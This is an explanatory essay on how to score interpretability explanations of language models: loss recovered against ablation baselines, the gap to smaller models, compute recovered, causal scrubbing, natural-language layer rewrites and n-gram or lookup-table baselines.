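A floor can also come from a unigram model, which predicts each token from its overall frequency, or a bigram model, which also uses the previous token. Neither requires ablation, so every method tested on the same text and tokens can share the floor. With enough text to count from, the bigram model has the lower loss and so gives a lower *R*.

These floors suit an explanation of an entire model. They are far too easy to beat for an explanation of one part, because the rest of the model still captures much more than word frequencies. With the invented bigram loss of 5.5 nats as the floor, deleting Gemma's layer-20 MLP would give an *R* of 95% without explaining anything.

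### Ranking methods and measuring knowledge

In April 2024, Leo Gao, who later published the autoencoder for GPT-4, asked why zero ablation should be the relevant baseline, since it drastically increased the loss in his experiments. He was commenting on the forum post that announced the gated autoencoder paper, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Like Shlegeris, he pointed to GPT-2, which he guessed would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on this scale. He suggested a score based on training compute instead.

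Nanda, one of the researchers behind the post, agreed that the floor was dubious and said he preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. But he thought this didn't affect their paper, which compared gated autoencoders with ordinary ones, because changing the floor would only rescale both sets of scores. Conmy added that they had used zero ablation mainly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic, and that an updated version would list the raw losses so anyone could rescale them.

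Nanda's reply is correct for the comparison he was making. If two autoencoders reconstruct the same site in the same model, the one with the lower loss scores better whichever floor is used. But the reply doesn't show that 90% is a lot. If Gao's guess is right, *s* is 90%, and an explanation of GPT-4 with an *R* of 90% has a *G* of zero.

### Explanations of a single part

*G* can also mislead, because it attributes all of the improvement over the smaller model to the explanation. In most replacement tests, the explanation replaces only one part of the large model and the rest runs as usual. Suppose a smaller model had a loss of 2.80 nats on the text where Gemma-7B has 2.543. With its layer-20 MLP set to zero, Gemma has a loss of 2.688, which is already 43% of the way from the smaller model's loss to the intact model's. An explanation of that MLP with an *R* of 90% would have a *G* of 94%,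 but 43 of those percentage points would come from the rest of Gemma.

The tester can check for this by computing *G* for the ablated model too. If *G* is above zero, the ablated model outperforms the smaller one, *s* is negative, and an empty explanation would appear to close part of the gap. The tester should then either report *R* for the single part, without any claim about smaller models, or replace enough of the large model that the ablated version falls below the smaller one. Augmentation tests don't have this problem, because the smaller model does the task itself and its unaided performance serves as the zero point.

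In the 2023 dialogue, Nanda cited an explanation of one attention head in GPT-2 small as mainly suppressing the copying of earlier words. This explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect on the loss, while a more specific version accounted for 30–40%. These figures are shares of what one head contributes, so they can't be compared with the *s* of a smaller model, which is a share of what a whole model contributes. Greenblatt described a test that would allow the comparison. He said he would be very impressed if researchers could explain arbitrary components of GPT-2 medium so well that replacing all of them with their explanations left a model as good as GPT-2 small. That result would have a *G* of zero, with GPT-2 small as the smaller model.

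### Scoring a stated hypothesis

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, gives one *R* for a hypothesis that covers many parts of a network. The tester writes the hypothesis as a diagram of computing steps and matches each step to a part of the network. Suppose a network reads three numbers and, according to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first one is greater than 3. Swapping part A's activations between an input beginning with 5 and one beginning with 8 should then not hurt the network's performance, since both numbers are greater than 3.

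The algorithm makes such swaps throughout the network, working back from the output. It replaces each part's activations with those from a random input that matches the original on the feature the part supposedly computes. Parts that play no role in the hypothesis get activations from any random input. The loss after all the swaps is the explanation loss in *R*. If the hypothesis is right, this loss should be about the same as the intact network's.

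Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They hypothesized that two attention heads detect whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. *R* was 88% when the hypothesis also specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it instead specified how the third head does, and 72% when it specified both.

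A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, which gives it more chances to fail. A hypothesis that treats the entire network as a single step that gives the right answers would score close to 100% but explain nothing. A score of 72% for a detailed account may therefore represent more understanding than 88% for a vague one, and *R* is hard to interpret without knowing how much the hypothesis specifies.

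The floor in this experiment was 4.30 nats, the loss after shuffling the network's answers among the strings. The researchers chose it because they wanted to explain the network's guesses, including its confidence. The intact network's loss was almost zero, and the most detailed hypothesis had a loss of 1.22. But only 26% of the strings were balanced, and forecasting 26% for every string gives a loss of 0.57. Treating that constant forecast as a very small model gives it an *s* of 87% and gives the hypothesis a *G* of −113%.

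The scrubbed network did beat the constant on accuracy. It was right on 82% of strings, whereas always answering "unbalanced" is right on 74%, so the hypothesis closes about 31% of the gap to the nearly perfect network. Loss and accuracy can disagree because loss penalizes confident mistakes severely, while accuracy counts all mistakes equally. The researchers still supported the explanation, and expected that recalibrating the scrubbed network's confidence would bring its loss well below the constant's. This case is a reason to include even a trivial predictor among the baselines.

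They also tested a popular account of induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In a two-layer model, on text where this strategy tends to help, the account had an *R* of 35%. Revising it to let information flow through more paths, and to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised *R* to 86%. A single score makes it easy to see whether a revision helped.

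A high *R* does not guarantee that the hypothesis is true. If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing cannot show which of them a part detects. It can also score a hypothesis too highly when the hypothesis omits a mechanism for suppressing mistakes. Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later called it the most reasonable metric for how much of a behaviour an explanation captures. He thought few others had adopted it partly because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad.

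### Rewriting a layer in plain English

Causal scrubbing moves the network's own activations around, and nobody has to compute anything from the words of the explanation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, made the words do the computing. Working at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, they replaced part of Pythia-160M with text explanations and a language model that read them. The procedure had five steps:

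1. They trained a transcoder to imitate the MLP in the model's sixth layer. It had 32,768 features, of which it kept the 32 strongest for each token.
2. A language model read passages that activated each feature and wrote a one-sentence explanation of it.
3. A second language model, Llama 3 8B, served as a simulator. For each feature it read the explanation and a new passage, and rated how strongly the feature should respond to the passage's last token.
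4. Paulo and Belrose adjusted the ratings so that each feature's predicted strengths had the same distribution as its real ones. This step, called quantile normalisation, keeps the order of a feature's ratings but turns most of them into zeros, since most features are rarely active.
5. They kept the 32 strongest predictions, had the transcoder's decoder turn them into an output for the layer, and measured the model's loss on the next token.

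With 10,000 passages and 32,768 features, the simulator had to make about 327 million predictions.

The intact model had a loss of 3.19 nats on these passages. The transcoder alone, with its real feature strengths, raised the loss to that of an early version of Pythia-160M that had seen only 25% of the training data. When the simulator supplied all the strengths, the loss matched that of a version that had seen 10–15%. Setting the MLP's output to zero did about the same damage, so *R* against zero ablation was close to zero. (Paulo and Belrose report the median change in loss, because a few passages have very large changes, and an *R* based on averages could differ somewhat.)

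They also replaced only some of the features. When they chose those with the best explanations, the model did only slightly better than if the simulator had ignored the explanations and predicted that every feature was inactive. When they chose features at random, the model did worse with the explanations than with those features set to zero. Without the normalisation step, the loss was far worse, comparable to that of a model that had barely begun training. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of the same layer, which they tested on 1,000 passages.

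Paulo and Belrose blame explanations that are too vague about when a feature should be inactive. Only 32 of the 32,768 features are active on each token. A simulator that correctly recognised inactive features 99% of the time would still activate more than 300 by mistake, ten times the number that should be active. The actual simulator recognised them only about 80% of the time, so it wrongly activated roughly 6,500 features per token. Normalisation removed many of these false activations, but it also removed many correct ones.

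This is one of the most direct tests of whether feature labels can replace the features, and the labels failed. The simulator had about 50 times as many parameters as the model it was helping to simulate, so the failure is probably not mainly due to a weak simulator. Still, the experiment covers only one layer of a small model and single-sentence explanations, and the outcome depended heavily on the normalisation. When Paulo and Belrose matched the ratings to the real distribution on the test passages themselves, the rewritten model did beat zero ablation. They expected a larger sample of ratings to bring the ordinary version closer to this result, but could not afford to collect one.

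They rewrote only one MLP because they thought rewriting all of them would probably make the model unusable. Greenblatt's test on GPT-2 medium would require rewriting every component and still matching a smaller model.

### The same score in weak-to-strong training

Researchers in another part of AI safety already use a smaller model as the floor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a large model on those imperfect labels. For a ceiling, they trained the same large model on correct answers. Their score, performance gap recovered, is

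(weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling performance − weak performance)

This is *G* with accuracy in place of loss. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes it in terms of error, which gives it exactly the same form as *G*. The weak model's error replaces the smaller-model loss, the student's error replaces the explanation loss, and the ceiling's error replaces the large-model loss.

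Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded the large model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the weak labels, raised this to nearly 80%. When the models predicted which of several chatbot responses people would prefer, the large model usually recovered about 10%. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size.

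These percentages are not a benchmark for explanations, because the student in weak-to-strong training is the large model and may already have the knowledge it needs. Burns and colleagues found that their largest models were often competitive with fully trained ones after seeing just five examples with correct answers in the prompt. A weak supervisor can therefore recover much of the gap by getting the student to use what it already knows, whereas an explanation given to a smaller model has to supply knowledge that model lacks.

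The score's practical problems also apply here. One is that the gap between the weak model and the strong ceiling has to be positive. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used Mistral-7B as the weak model and Llama3-8B as the strong one. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the weak model scored 89.4% and the strong ceiling was 89.1%, so there was no gap to recover and the paper left the recovery score blank.

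A small gap also makes the score unstable. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports results for one pair of models on two sets of mathematics problems. On a set of 500 problems, the weak model scored 11.4% and the strong ceiling was 19.6%. On a larger set, MATH5000, the figures were 9.3% and 20.1%. A student that scored 15.5% on both sets would have recovered 50% of the gap on the smaller set and 57% on the larger one. The gap on the smaller set is 41 problems, so each additional correct answer raises the recovery score by more than two percentage points.

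Choosing the best result after looking at the answers also inflates the score. Burns and colleagues tested stopping training at whichever moment gave the best performance measured against the correct answers. On the language tasks, this raised the gap recovered by 15 percentage points over the end of training. A tester who tries many explanations and reports the best one inflates the score in the same way, so they should choose the explanation on one set of questions and compute *G* on another. If they publish the losses of the floor, the smaller model, the large model and the explanation along with the scores, readers can recompute *R* and *G* with a different baseline.

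## Converting recovered loss into training compute

*G* depends on which smaller model the tester picks. An explanation may close half of the gap when measured from one smaller model and none of it when measured from a slightly better one. A tester can avoid this choice by comparing the explanation with a range of weaker models to find how much training compute gives the same loss. That compute, as a share of the compute used to train the large model, is called pretraining compute recovered. If the share is 10%, a model trained with a tenth of the large model's compute would reach the same loss as the explanation. *G* is zero when measured from that model, positive from any weaker one and negative from any stronger one.

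In the 2023 dialogue, Greenblatt proposed scoring explanations of a whole language model by finding where their absolute loss falls on a curve of loss against training compute. He chose compute because he cared about the gap between GPT-2 small and GPT-4, which takes up almost all of a compute scale but only a small part near the top of a scale that starts from word frequencies.

### From a loss to a share of compute

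The tester first measures the loss with the explanation in place, then finds that loss on a curve showing how loss falls as training compute grows. The curve must use the same text and context length as the measurement. Finally, the tester divides the compute at that point by the large model's total training compute.

The curve of loss against training compute can come from earlier checkpoints of the large model. If the model reached the explanation's loss 12% of the way through training, the score is 12%. The curve can also come from smaller models that other people have trained to completion. The tester then looks for the one with the same loss and compares its training compute with the large model's.

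The two curves give different numbers because a checkpoint is an unfinished model. Developers usually make each training step smaller towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss, but an early checkpoint is saved before this happens. It also has the full model's size, which may be a poor choice for a run with less compute. A developer who planned for 12% of the compute from the start could pick a better size, shrink the steps before the end and reach a lower loss. Because a well-planned model needs less compute than a checkpoint to reach the same loss, the checkpoint curve usually gives the explanation a higher score.

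In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Bushnaq used finished models. He estimated scores from the Chinchilla scaling curves, which give the lowest loss a developer can expect from a given amount of compute. He also suggested keeping the number of training tokens fixed and calculating how many parameters a model would need to get the same loss.

This variant is easy to apply to the Pythia models because their developers trained every size on the same amount of text, which makes training compute roughly proportional to the number of parameters. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Pythia-6.9B with a sparse autoencoder spliced in did slightly worse than Pythia-1.4B, so the spliced model recovers a little less than a fifth of Pythia-6.9B's compute.

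If no finished model has the right loss, the tester can interpolate. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026), a paper on a new attention mechanism, gives an example from outside interpretability. The researchers trained standard transformers of several sizes, evaluated every model on the same 67 million tokens, and interpolated between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale. By this measure, their 834-million-parameter model with the new mechanism was only as good as a standard transformer with 456 million parameters.

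### The GPT-4 autoencoder

Gao and colleagues published the first prominent result of this kind in June 2024. When they substituted their 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder had an *R* of 98.2% against zero ablation. They gave this figure only in a footnote because they too considered zero ablation a misleading baseline.

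The researchers placed the autoencoder five-sixths of the way through the network and used passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. GPT-4 still computed the activations up to that layer as usual, so the 10% measures how much is lost when those activations pass through a few active features. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the work, lists understanding how the model computes and uses the features as a separate task. It also estimates that mapping all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

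Bushnaq considered this the best score anyone had reported. He guessed that most other autoencoders would recover 1% to 10% of the compute or even less, although he found most papers' results hard to convert.

### A decomposed model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took apart the weights, instead of the activations, of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents, plus a leftover that they trained to be negligible. Each subcomponent is the product of two vectors, one determining what it reads and the other what it writes. A second network estimated how necessary each subcomponent was for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. About 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use, and an average of 205 of them scored above zero on any one token.

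The researchers then ran the model without the leftover, switching off different sets of subcomponents, and looked up each loss on the model's own training curve.

| What remains of the model | Loss (nats) | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary subcomponents, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
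| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% is little evidence of understanding, because keeping every subcomponent switched on simplifies nothing. It shows that the subcomponents add up to almost the original weights. The 12% corresponds more closely to the claim that about 205 subcomponents are enough for each token. The 27% comes from the row with random strengths, where a completely unnecessary subcomponent keeps half its strength on average, so it does not show what the necessary subcomponents can do alone.

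Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless put more weight on the random test than on complete removal. They say they could have made the loss after complete removal almost perfect by training for it, without capturing any more of the model's computation. Random strengths make this harder, and strengths chosen by an adversary make it harder still. With adversarial strengths, the KL divergence from the original model's outputs, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of optimisation and 25 nats after 160. Each compute share in the table therefore applies only to the removal method used to measure it.

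### Why small losses cost so much compute

A loss of 3.02 is only 11% higher than 2.71. If the floor were uniform guessing over the model's vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, it would have an *R* of 96%, but it corresponds to only 8% of the training compute.

The reason is that loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Researchers often describe the relationship with a power law, in which loss *L* is proportional to compute *C* to the power −α. If the original model has loss *L*₀ and compute *C*₀, solving for compute gives

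*C* / *C*₀ = (*L*₀ / *L*)^(1/α)

An α of about 0.04 roughly fits the table, so the exponent 1/α is about 25. For a loss of 2.94, the ratio *L*₀ / *L* is 2.71 / 2.94, or 0.922. Raising this ratio to the 25th power gives 0.13, close to the measured 12%, so a loss 8.5% higher than *L*₀ corresponds to about one-eighth of the compute.

Most of the drop in compute comes from the first increases in loss. The rise from 2.71 to 2.84 corresponds to a drop of 73 percentage points in compute, while the rise from 2.94 to 3.02 corresponds to a drop of four. Rounding also matters at the low end of the loss scale, because the table gives losses to only two decimal places. The difference between 2.71 and 2.72 could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02 nats.

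Bushnaq also thought that the same change in outputs probably reflects far more internal damage in GPT-4 than in GPT-2. If someone destroyed 95% of GPT-4's circuits, the remaining 5% might still predict most common tokens roughly correctly. This is a hypothesis about how knowledge is stored, but it agrees with the quantization account of scaling, in which most of what a large model has learned is rarely needed.

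### Problems with the conversion

One commenter replied to Bushnaq that finding the right scaling curve is usually quite hard, and they preferred to report the change in loss. It is hard for a closed model, because the developer may be the only one with smaller versions from the same training recipe. For an open model with public checkpoints, the tester only has to evaluate some of them on the test text. Fitting a power law is riskier than interpolating between measured points, especially outside the measured range, because part of the loss comes from unpredictable text and will not fall with more compute.

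Few researchers make the conversion. Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one result to compare with their own, the one for the GPT-4 autoencoder. Two other papers from 2026, *Aligned Training* and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, still report the share of loss recovered relative to zeroing the activations. Readers can convert such scores only if the papers also give the underlying losses and a suitable curve exists.

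The score also depends on which part of the network the explanation replaces. Paulo and Belrose compared their rewritten Pythia-160M with earlier checkpoints by share of training data, which for a single model is nearly the same as share of compute. Their text explanations of one MLP recovered 10–15% on this measure, but an empty explanation would have done about as well, because zeroing the MLP did similar damage. In the residual stream, an empty explanation would recover almost nothing, because all the information that later layers receive has to pass through the replacement. Reporting the compute recovered after ablation alongside the explanation's score lets readers see this difference.

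Models also differ in how efficiently their developers used compute. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that comparing their result with GPT-4's assumes that both models were similarly close to the best use of their training compute. Their own model was far from this optimum. They trained it for 100,000 steps on batches of 1,024 passages with 512 tokens each, or about 52 billion tokens. This is nearly 800 tokens per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla curves put the optimum at around 20. A small model improves little in the last part of such a long run, so even a slight increase in loss matches a much earlier point in its training, which makes the score stricter.

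Using checkpoints had the opposite effect. The learning rate was still 97% of its maximum 12% of the way through training, so a run planned to end there would have reached a lower loss than the checkpoint did. Gao and colleagues instead defined their score by the compute needed to train a model with a comparable loss. It is hard to say which method would perform better if both used the same kind of curve.

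Finally, the two results cover different amounts of the network. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4. Bushnaq had pointed out that studying circuits of features requires autoencoders at several layers at once, which may degrade the model further. The later decomposition covers all four layers together, and Bushnaq and colleagues consider its 8% to 27% favourable compared with 10% from a single layer. But they did not decompose the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations back into tokens, which contain more than half of the model's 67 million parameters. The network that selects the necessary subcomponents also takes the original model's activations as input, including those at later tokens, so the subcomponents do not run entirely on their own. Nobody has shown that the method does as well on a model close to GPT-4's size.

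The commenter who preferred to report the change in loss agreed that the drop in effective compute was real and easy to overlook. But they guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway, and wanted to judge them by practical tasks. These positions are compatible, because a researcher can use one feature to detect or change a behaviour even if the full set of features loses 90% of the effective compute. However, that success would not be evidence that the features contain most of what the large model knows.

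### Scoring the words instead of the reconstruction

A perfect score is easy to get if the explanation doesn't have to be readable. As Bushnaq noted, a researcher who describes the activations in terms of the network's own neurons gets perfect reconstruction but learns nothing. A commenter on his post proposed also measuring explainability, meaning whether someone can state the necessary and sufficient conditions for each feature to activate.

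Greenblatt's stricter version combines the two measures. In the 2023 dialogue, he proposed measuring the training compute accounted for by the best available explanations of randomly chosen autoencoder components. The explanations could take a lot of effort to produce and could refer to earlier components or to statistics of the data, but they had to be in English. Only what a person could get from reading the explanation would count, so the exact feature strengths that an autoencoder supplies would not.

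In April 2024, he said he would bet against mild changes to sparse autoencoders producing short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75% of the training compute of a model's components. By his definition, an explanation meets this threshold if explaining every part of the model equally well, and running the explanations in its place, would match the performance of a model trained with more than 75% of the original compute. He would have been very interested to see this even for a tiny part of a realistic model after a huge amount of work.

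The threshold is demanding because, in the 67-million-parameter model, 75% of the compute corresponds to a loss increase of only 0.02 to 0.03 nats. If the damage were spread evenly over the 24 matrices and added up, each explanation could raise the loss by only about a thousandth of a nat. A good result on one component is therefore weak evidence about the whole model unless the tester measures the loss very precisely. Errors in different components may also make each other worse.

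Lee Sharkey, whose research agenda had prompted the bet, replied that autoencoders were the best available method and that imperfect methods often lead to scientific progress. He wondered whether Greenblatt's real objection was to the goal. Greenblatt saw no clear reason the goal should be impossible, but he thought it was very hard and put the chance of full success before AI massively speeds up the research at about 5%. Sharkey later co-authored the parameter decomposition paper. Its result does not settle the bet, because its method is more than a mild change to autoencoders and its compute shares measure the pieces rather than anyone's description of them.

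Direct tests of descriptions, such as the one by Paulo and Belrose, have had poor results so far. Gao and colleagues tried a kind of explanation that takes less compute on GPT-2 small, made of short token patterns with wildcards. For each feature, a program took passages that activated it, found the shortest ending that still did so, and checked which tokens in that ending could be replaced by any other token. The researchers then used the patterns to predict how strongly every feature at layer 8 would activate, and ran the rest of the model on the predictions. In the best case, the model did better than a bigram model, so the patterns had explained something. But training a bigram model takes hardly any compute, and the patterns lost most of what the autoencoder had preserved. Token patterns are too simple to describe many features, so the test shows how poor these explanations were, not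 how well the best possible English descriptions would do.

### Fine-tuning around the autoencoder

Some of the lost compute may be easy to recover. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps the autoencoder fixed and trains the language model to work with it, using low-rank adaptation, which adds a small trainable correction to the model's weights. With existing autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, this closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss between the spliced model and the original. The idea had come up in the 2023 dialogue as a possible answer to the worry that replacing part of a network pushes the rest into unfamiliar states.

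Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, kept the language model fixed and fine-tuned the autoencoder instead. Autoencoders usually learn to reproduce activations. For the last 25 million tokens of training, Karvonen also trained them to preserve the model's output probabilities, which reduced the gap by 20% to 50%.

If loss follows a power law in compute, halving a small gap in loss changes the compute share to roughly its square root, so an autoencoder that recovered 10% of the compute would recover about 32%.

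This does not mean that anyone understands three times as much. Low-rank adaptation leaves the autoencoder and its feature labels unchanged, so a person reading them learns nothing new. The later layers may have learned to repair the autoencoder's errors, or the trained correction may have learned part of the task itself. The explanation also now fits an altered model instead of the original it was meant to explain.

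Karvonen's results suggest that much of the improvement comes from correcting a simple error. Several kinds of fine-tuning gave similar gains, and combining them added little. A rank-2 correction to the autoencoder captured more than half of the benefit. If one simple error accounts for much of the damage, the original compute score made the features look worse than they were, and the higher score may be a fairer measure of the information they preserve. It does not measure the features' other qualities, though, and on SAEBench, fine-tuning made some autoencoders better at isolating known concepts in single features but worse at removing a misleading association from a classifier.

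*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows how much a trained correction can do without any new features. The researchers kept only some of the neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B, which changed the model's outputs greatly, then trained a linear map to adjust the output of the remaining neurons. The repaired model's outputs were closer to the original's than those of a model with transcoders, although its activations were further from the original's. The researchers conclude that the neurons already contained what mattered for the outputs, and that transcoders also capture structure that does not affect behaviour.

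Interpretability can also improve while the loss stays the same. In one setup in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of loss recovered was 0.961 both before and after a twentyfold increase in training data, while an automated score for how well a language model could explain the features rose from 0.717 to 0.783. Converting 0.961 into training compute would be more informative, but it would give the same number for both autoencoders.

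## Choosing and matching the smaller model

Suppose a small model solves 30% of a set of programming problems, and 42% after reading an explanation of how a larger model solves them. The explanation may have supplied knowledge that the small model lacked, but a page of worked solutions or some practice on similar problems might have helped as much. The tester has to run these alternatives as baselines to find out. Beating a baseline below rules out the rival account listed beside it.

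| Baseline | What it has to work with | Rival account of a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency or n-gram predictor | Counts of short word sequences | The explanation restores only local word statistics |
| Smaller model of the same family | General training on similar text | Any competent language model would do as well |
| Earlier checkpoint of the large model | The large model's size and part of its training | The explanation covers only what the large model learned early |
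| Small model fine-tuned on the task | Practice problems with correct answers | The small model lacked only practice or the answer format |
| Small model distilled from the large one | The large model's outputs on practice problems | The outputs alone would convey the same knowledge |
| Small model with a few large-model outputs in its prompt | A handful of worked examples | Any sample of the large model's work would help as much |

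The unaided smaller model is the usual baseline for *G*. Any other baseline can replace it in the formula, and *G* then measures what the explanation adds beyond that baseline.

A replacement test needs the first three baselines. An augmentation test also needs the small models with extra training or examples, because they are other ways of teaching a small model. In a prediction test, a distilled model is a tough competitor, since it has already learned to imitate the model whose behaviour the explanation is supposed to predict. (Explanations derived from the smaller model and predictors that see only transcripts are controls for what the text and its reader contribute.)

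### Smaller models and earlier checkpoints

A smaller model of the same family usually has the same tokenizer and similar training data, but less capacity. An earlier checkpoint has the large model's full capacity but less training. A baseline nearly as good as the large model supports a stronger claim, but leaves a narrower gap and a noisier score. Testers with enough compute should run baselines of several sizes and report *G* against each. They should also check how the developer made the small model, because a model trained on a larger model's outputs is already distilled.

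Very early checkpoints are weak baselines because simple word statistics can account for most of the variation in their predictions. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They predicted the logarithm of the probability that each model gave to a word in a sentence, using only the word's frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding text. At a peak early in training, these three measures accounted for 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model.

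The share fell later in training, most of all for the largest models, but it never dropped below half. Smaller models stayed closer to plain word frequencies, while larger ones moved towards those of longer sequences. An explanation that accounts for half of the variance in a large model's word probabilities therefore does no better than three simple numbers. These numbers can't replace the model, though, because the regression estimates the probability of a word it is given and doesn't produce probabilities for all possible words.

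### N-gram predictors

An n-gram predictor finds every place in a body of text where the last few tokens occur in the same order, counts which tokens came next, and predicts the next token from those counts. If the sequence never occurs, the predictor backs off to a shorter one.

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how much of a transformer's behaviour n-gram counts can reproduce. Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and defined 378 rules that use up to seven preceding tokens. For each of those tokens, a rule either keeps it, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows that exact phrase, while another counts what follows "the [any word] dog".

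For every token in 100 unseen stories, Nguyen picked the rule whose predictions came closest to the model's. The rule and the model agreed on the most likely next token 78% of the time, or 79% with a different measure of closeness. For a model trained on Wikipedia, agreement was 68%.

These figures are too generous to use as a baseline, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction. Specifying one of 378 rules can take up to 8.6 bits. The model's loss on the stories was 1.11 nats, or about 1.6 bits per token, so the choice of rule could carry more information than the model needs to encode the token. Nguyen therefore calls the result a description of the model and not an explanation, which would have to predict which rule applies.

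A single rule that always uses the longest matching sequence, up to seven tokens, agreed with the model 56.7% of the time, compared with 30% when it had one token of context. The fair n-gram baseline for this model is therefore 56.7%. An explanation that predicted the model's top choice 60% of the time would close less than 8% of the gap between that baseline and perfect agreement.

N-gram baselines get easier to beat as models grow. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that scores from a 5-gram predictor correlate at 0.57 with Pythia-70M's predictions but only 0.44 with Pythia-2.8B's. Beating the predictor is therefore weaker evidence about a large model than about a small one. The comparison still takes little compute, and an explanation that fails it needs no further testing.

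### Token lookup tables

The same idea applies to explanations of single neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One copy of GPT-4 explained each neuron from passages that activated it, and another used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe this procedure in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Paulo and Belrose later used a similar one.

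Most scores were low, and they fell in deeper layers. In layer 10, the average was 0.147, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance. Scores also dropped sharply for explanations of neurons from larger models.

Bills and colleagues compared explanations with a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for each token and ignores the rest of the passage. An explanation that does no better than this table may have captured only which words the neuron responds to. But the table is not a matched baseline, because it can hold about 50,000 numbers for one neuron, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, while the explanation is a short piece of text. An explanation that does only as well as the table has still compressed it a great deal.

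The study also had a better-matched baseline, in which GPT-4 wrote explanations from the top entries of the lookup table without seeing any passages. These explanations had the same form and the same reader as the ones being tested, so a difference in scores would show what the explainer gained from context.

The tables also helped the researchers decide which neurons to study. Dan Mossing compared explanations with the token baselines and found many non-trivial neurons, including some that respond to similes. EleutherAI later estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the lower price, a tester can afford to produce as many baseline explanations as real ones.

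### Building the baseline into the model

If a lookup table can reproduce much of what a feature does, a researcher can supply the table separately so that the features can capture the rest. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. They then gave autoencoders a table with one vector per token and added each token's vector to the reconstruction.

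On GPT-2 small, autoencoders with the table used about 25% fewer active features than ordinary ones to reconstruct activations equally well. At three layers of Pythia-1.4B, ordinary autoencoders raised the loss by 7.6%, 8.1% and 15.5%, while those with a table raised it by 4.5%, 5.5% and 12.1%. Dooms and Wilhelm trained these autoencoders only briefly, so longer training might change the comparison. They also rated the complexity of 20 features from each of several GPT-2 autoencoders, without knowing which autoencoder each feature came from. For one design, the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although 20 features are too few to be conclusive.

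*VASAE*, a 2026 method, trains features to line up with the model's token vocabulary and names each after the nearest token, without reducing reconstruction quality. These names are easy to read, but a tester should compare them with a lookup table to see whether they add anything.

A tester can apply the same idea to mean ablation in a replacement test by taking a separate average for each token. This makes the test stricter because an explanation then gets credit only for what it captures about the context.

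### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI researchers also built a bigram table, which stores the frequencies of token pairs, into models they designed to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections for a researcher to trace. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The bigram table meant that the sparse weights didn't have to memorise the token-pair frequencies.

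The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when they mean-ablated everything outside it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model, in which nearly all weights are nonzero.

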